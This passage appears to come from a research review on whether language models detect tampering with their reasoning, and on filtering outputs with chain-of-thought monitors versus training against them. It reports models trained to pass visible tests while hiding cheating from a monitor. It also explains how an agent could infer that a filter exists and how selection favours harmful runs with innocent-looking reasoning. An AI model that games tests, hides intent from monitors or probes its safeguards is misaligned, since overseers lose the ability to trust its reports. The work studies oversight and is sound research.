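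Each model's score is the average of how often it detected inserted text and how often it correctly claimed its own. Guessing gives 50%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored between 55% and 68%, depending on where the text was. It always claimed its own text, so its top score means it detected only about 35% of insertions. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3 detected almost none.

The table shows Opus 4.5's results. "Resisted" means that its final answer departed from the one the inserted text argued for.

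| Place of the inserted text | Detected | Detected when the text imitated the model's own answers | Detected but followed | Resisted but not detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 34% | 6% | 11% | 25% |
| Start of the reply | 35% | 0% | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier turn | 9% | 0% | 4% | 28% |

The wording of the question made a large difference, with lower scores when it didn't mention insertion. When Wang and colleagues let Opus 4.5 reason before it answered, its score for detecting inserted reasoning rose from 72% to 96% in one comparison. The test format may also have made the insertions easier to detect. Outsiders can't write into a closed model's hidden reasoning, so the researchers put a tagged block of thinking into the visible reply. Opus 4.5 rarely writes such a tag in answer to a casual question, and 97% of its explanations for detecting inserted reasoning cited an unusual structure.

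Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, found weaker detection. They gave mathematics, science and general knowledge questions to four open-weight models: GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B. They altered half of the chains of thought, warned the models that someone might have done so, and asked for a yes or no. The models did only slightly better than chance, which was again 50%, and the difference was often not significant. Even when the second half of the reasoning was missing, most results on the two larger question sets did not differ significantly from chance. With about 200 questions in each set, those results were within about 7 points of 50%.

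The two studies agree more than their headline results suggest. The open-weight models in Wang and colleagues' test also did badly, and Napa and colleagues could not test closed models. Detection also depends on the kind of edit. When Napa and colleagues told the models that someone had changed one step and asked which, the models identified an irrelevant sentence about the Amazon rainforest in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases, but a deleted or paraphrased step in only a few percent. In a separate yes-or-no test, accuracy fell below chance when the inserted sentence was on topic but didn't follow from the previous step. The models detected changes to another model's reasoning about as well as changes to their own, so they were probably detecting anomalies rather than recognizing text they hadn't written.

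Asking models to watch for changes while they are still reasoning doesn't seem to help. Napa and colleagues also tested this, and accuracy was usually similar or lower. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found signs that a model doesn't work out whether its text was changed until it has to report it. They asked Llama-3.1-70B to think of a food, started its reply with "Haggis is", and had it say afterwards whether someone else had written the beginning. Across five such topics, the model assigned a probability of 56% to 99% to reporting an insertion.

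They then replaced the model's stored intermediate results for the user's question with those from a request to describe haggis. The stored plan now matched the reply, and the probability fell below 1% for four topics and to 16% for the fifth. The replacement worked even when made after the reply was complete, which suggests that the model compares its plan with its text when it reports.

Results from one setting are a poor guide to another. With Wang and colleagues' standard question, Opus 4.5 scored 80% on coding transcripts and 52% on ordinary chats, while GPT-5.2 scored 41% and 74%. Some clues were accidents of the test, such as hidden tags that the software had added to certain messages and that Opus 4.5 cited as evidence. Some models were also more likely to claim a transcript as their own if the work in it had succeeded.

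### Reacting without a question

Models almost never mention an edit unprompted. Wang and colleagues replaced one assistant turn in ordinary conversations and asked 14 models to continue. Fewer than 1% of any model's replies mentioned tampering. In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) replaced the word "the" with an unrelated word, such as "canoe", while 19 open-weight models were writing. Most replies became incoherent or fixated on the odd word, but fewer than 0.1% said that someone had substituted a word. Models that commented on the odd word usually blamed a typo, their own joke or the user's question.

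The edits still affected what the models wrote next. In all 19 models, the tokens that followed a swap were less probable on average than tokens in an unedited answer. G. and Lindsey measured a related quantity, entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more possible next tokens. Five models read their own and one another's answers to the same 20 prompts, and each had the lowest entropy on its own answers. The difference was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats (units of the natural logarithm) in those with about 70 billion. A version of Llama without chat training showed no difference.

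This sensitivity doesn't explain the model's reports. When G. and Lindsey transferred only the part of the internal change that tracks entropy and surprise, the model's report stayed the same, but transferring everything else reversed it. A model can therefore react to foreign text without being able to say that the text is foreign.

Macar and colleagues suggested two reasons why models ignore edited reasoning: the model treats the text as "not me", or the text isn't relevant to its plan. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that models resist inserted text more because its content conflicts with their usual answer than because they recognise that someone else wrote it. Having other models reword the inserted arguments without changing the position multiplied the odds of detection by 4.7 to 22.7 in the three Claude models, but hardly affected resistance. Arguing against the model's usual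 answer instead of for it multiplied the odds of resistance by 6.5 to 32.4, depending on the model.

On questions about ethics or power-seeking, Opus 4.5 resisted inserted reasoning 87% of the time, compared with 49% on the harmless questions. But its detection score fell from 67% to 53%. It usually treated the inserted text as its own mistake or objected to the question. A model could therefore resist an inserted safe sentence without suspecting an edit.

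### What selected text gives away

Wang and colleagues warn that a model able to recognise edits could learn which safeguards are being applied to it. Selection has an advantage over editing here because the model itself sampled every kept sentence in the context where it appears. This also holds for SMC, since a copied particle keeps its whole history. Detection fell when inserted text imitated Opus 4.5's own answers, which supports the argument, since selection needs no imitation. The advantage disappears if a guard adds an explanation of why it blocked an action to the agent's context, because the agent did not write that text.

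Text that a selector keeps can still be unusual for the model. Suppose a model asked to think of a food would choose haggis once in 1,000 runs, and a selector keeps only that draft. The context is then identical to one in which a person typed "Haggis is" at the start of the reply, so the model must react the same way. G. and Lindsey found that such openings raised entropy in all eight topics they tried, even though the model had written the openings itself in answer to a more specific request. In another experiment, they added single tokens from different ranks of the model's own distribution, and the less likely tokens tended to raise entropy more. These are the closest published results to a test of strong selection.

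Weaker selection also reduces how much a single text can reveal about whether it was selected. In the earlier example, an agent without access to a file makes a safe plan with probability 0.69, and a perfect filter passes only safe plans. An observer who knows the filter's rule does best by calling every safe plan "selected" and every harmful one "unselected". This labels all of the selected plans and 31% of the unselected ones correctly, an average of 65.5%, compared with 50% by chance. If only one plan in a thousand is safe, the same rule averages 99.95%.

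For best-of-n, the n-times limit also applies to detection. If a test reads only the text and wrongly flags 1% of unselected outputs, it can flag at most 4% of outputs from best-of-four. Editing has no such limit, because one sentence written by a person that the model would almost never produce can be conclusive evidence of editing.

Weak evidence adds up over many decisions. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that a filter exists, then remembers 20 of its plans and sees that all were safe. If it normally makes harmful plans 31% of the time, this would happen without a filter only about six times in 10,000, so it should now be more than 99.9% sure that a filter exists. To draw this conclusion, the agent must know its normal rate of harmful plans. If that rate were 1%, the same record would raise its estimate only from 50% to 55%. A filter on a model that seldom misbehaves is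 therefore hard to detect from the model's outputs. An agent might also learn about selection from other sources, such as documents that describe the system it runs in.

No published study seems to have measured whether models can infer selection in any of these ways. All three groups that asked models to report tampering tested inserted, deleted or rewritten text. A model that suspects selection still has to get its text past the scorer, so noticing selection matters less than noticing editing.

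### Harm that selection leaves in place

Selection can't supply a safe plan that the model almost never samples, because the system will reach its cap and abstain first. A scorer also can't reject harm that it doesn't detect. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) show that a monitor, a model that reads another model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, may fail to extract information that the reasoning contains, or may extract it but judge it badly. A better monitor can reduce both errors, but it can't recover information that the reasoning doesn't contain. Drawing more candidates doesn't help either if every candidate leaves out the same fact.

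More generally, extra samples remove only mistakes that vary from sample to sample. If a model misunderstands a request in the same way every time, every draft contains the mistake. Some shared errors are not in any particular sentence, so there is no sentence to reject. For example, when Macar and colleagues gave a model hints towards wrong answers, it wrote "Wait" 30% less often. Every draft written after such a hint has the same tendency.

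### Selection pressure and training pressure

Training against a monitor changes the model's weights. If a run earns more reward when the monitor flags nothing, training reinforces whatever the model did in that run, which can include leaving the harmful part of a plan unwritten. Selection rejects the runs that the monitor flags but doesn't change the weights, so the model learns nothing from its rejected drafts.

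But selection favours reasoning that merely looks safe. Suppose 90% of an agent's runs are harmless, 8% are harmful with the plan openly stated, and 2% are harmful with innocent-looking reasoning. A monitor that rejects only the openly harmful runs reduces the harmful share from 10% to about 2.2% (2 of every 92 remaining runs). However, all the remaining harmful runs have innocent-looking reasoning, compared with a fifth of harmful runs before selection. Someone who reads only the kept runs would find no warning signs, so developers should also save and study the rejected ones. If a second model then ranks the kept runs by helpfulness, safety hacking can raise the harmful share again.

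Korbak, Perez and Buckley showed that ideal training has the same kind of target distribution as selection, so in theory training can give the same result. Ideal training against this monitor would also leave about 2.2% of runs harmful. Real training can do worse because what a model learns on one task carries over to others. It could turn the 8% of runs that are openly harmful into harmful runs with innocent-looking reasoning. The total would then stay at 10%, and the monitor would raise no alarms.

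Training can also go on for thousands of updates, while best-of-n makes any output at most n times as likely. That limit no longer holds if a developer repeatedly trains the model on the selected outputs, because the increases multiply from round to round. They also multiply when a system selects at every step. The same pressure can arise by accident. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several possible causes of unreadable reasoning, including a grader that receives the chain of thought when it should judge only the answer.

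Training a model against a monitor can make the monitor almost useless. In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), Anwar, Bakker and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to pass visible programming tests while a monitor read its reasoning and penalised signs of cheating. They then chose a version of the model that often failed hidden tests without showing this in its reasoning. The monitor caught 1.4% of its cheating programs and wrongly flagged 2.9% of the others. If half of the programs cheated, a filter using this monitor would raise the cheating share from 50% to 50.4%, because it would reject honest programs more often than cheating ones. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* reports similar hiding in open models that were rewarded for both task performance and the monitor's approval.

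*Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* describes earlier results on this effect as inconsistent, since reasoning stayed readable in some experiments despite the pressure. In OpenAI's *Evaluating Chain of Thought Monitorability*, most of the frontier reasoning models tested were fairly easy to monitor, and ordinary reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not seem to make them much harder to monitor. A related OpenAI paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, reports that its tests detected a decline in monitorability when researchers deliberately rewarded or penalised the reasoning itself.

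Reasoning can also become less informative when no monitor is involved. In their earlier paper, Anwar and colleagues observed hidden reasoning without any pressure on the chain of thought. In the later one, they trained GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly. After 200 training steps, a judge model's rating of the reasoning's completeness and readability on a set of science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. A selector that doesn't change the weights doesn't add to this problem, but any loss caused by earlier training remains.

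Further training can partly reverse the damage. Anwar and colleagues rewarded reasoning that made the model's output easier to predict than other reasoning for the same prompt did. They gave extra attention to the least informative chains and limited how far the link between reasoning and output could change. The reward used no monitor, so it did not teach the model what a particular monitor looks for. In the model that hid its cheating, this training raised the share of cheating programs that the monitor caught from 1.4% to 37.4%, with false alarms at 3.9%. Rewarding longer reasoning instead produced chains of about the same length but raised the share caught only to 3.9%. If half of the programs cheated, the same filter would now reduce the cheating share to about 39%, still far too high for a safeguard that relies on this monitor alone.
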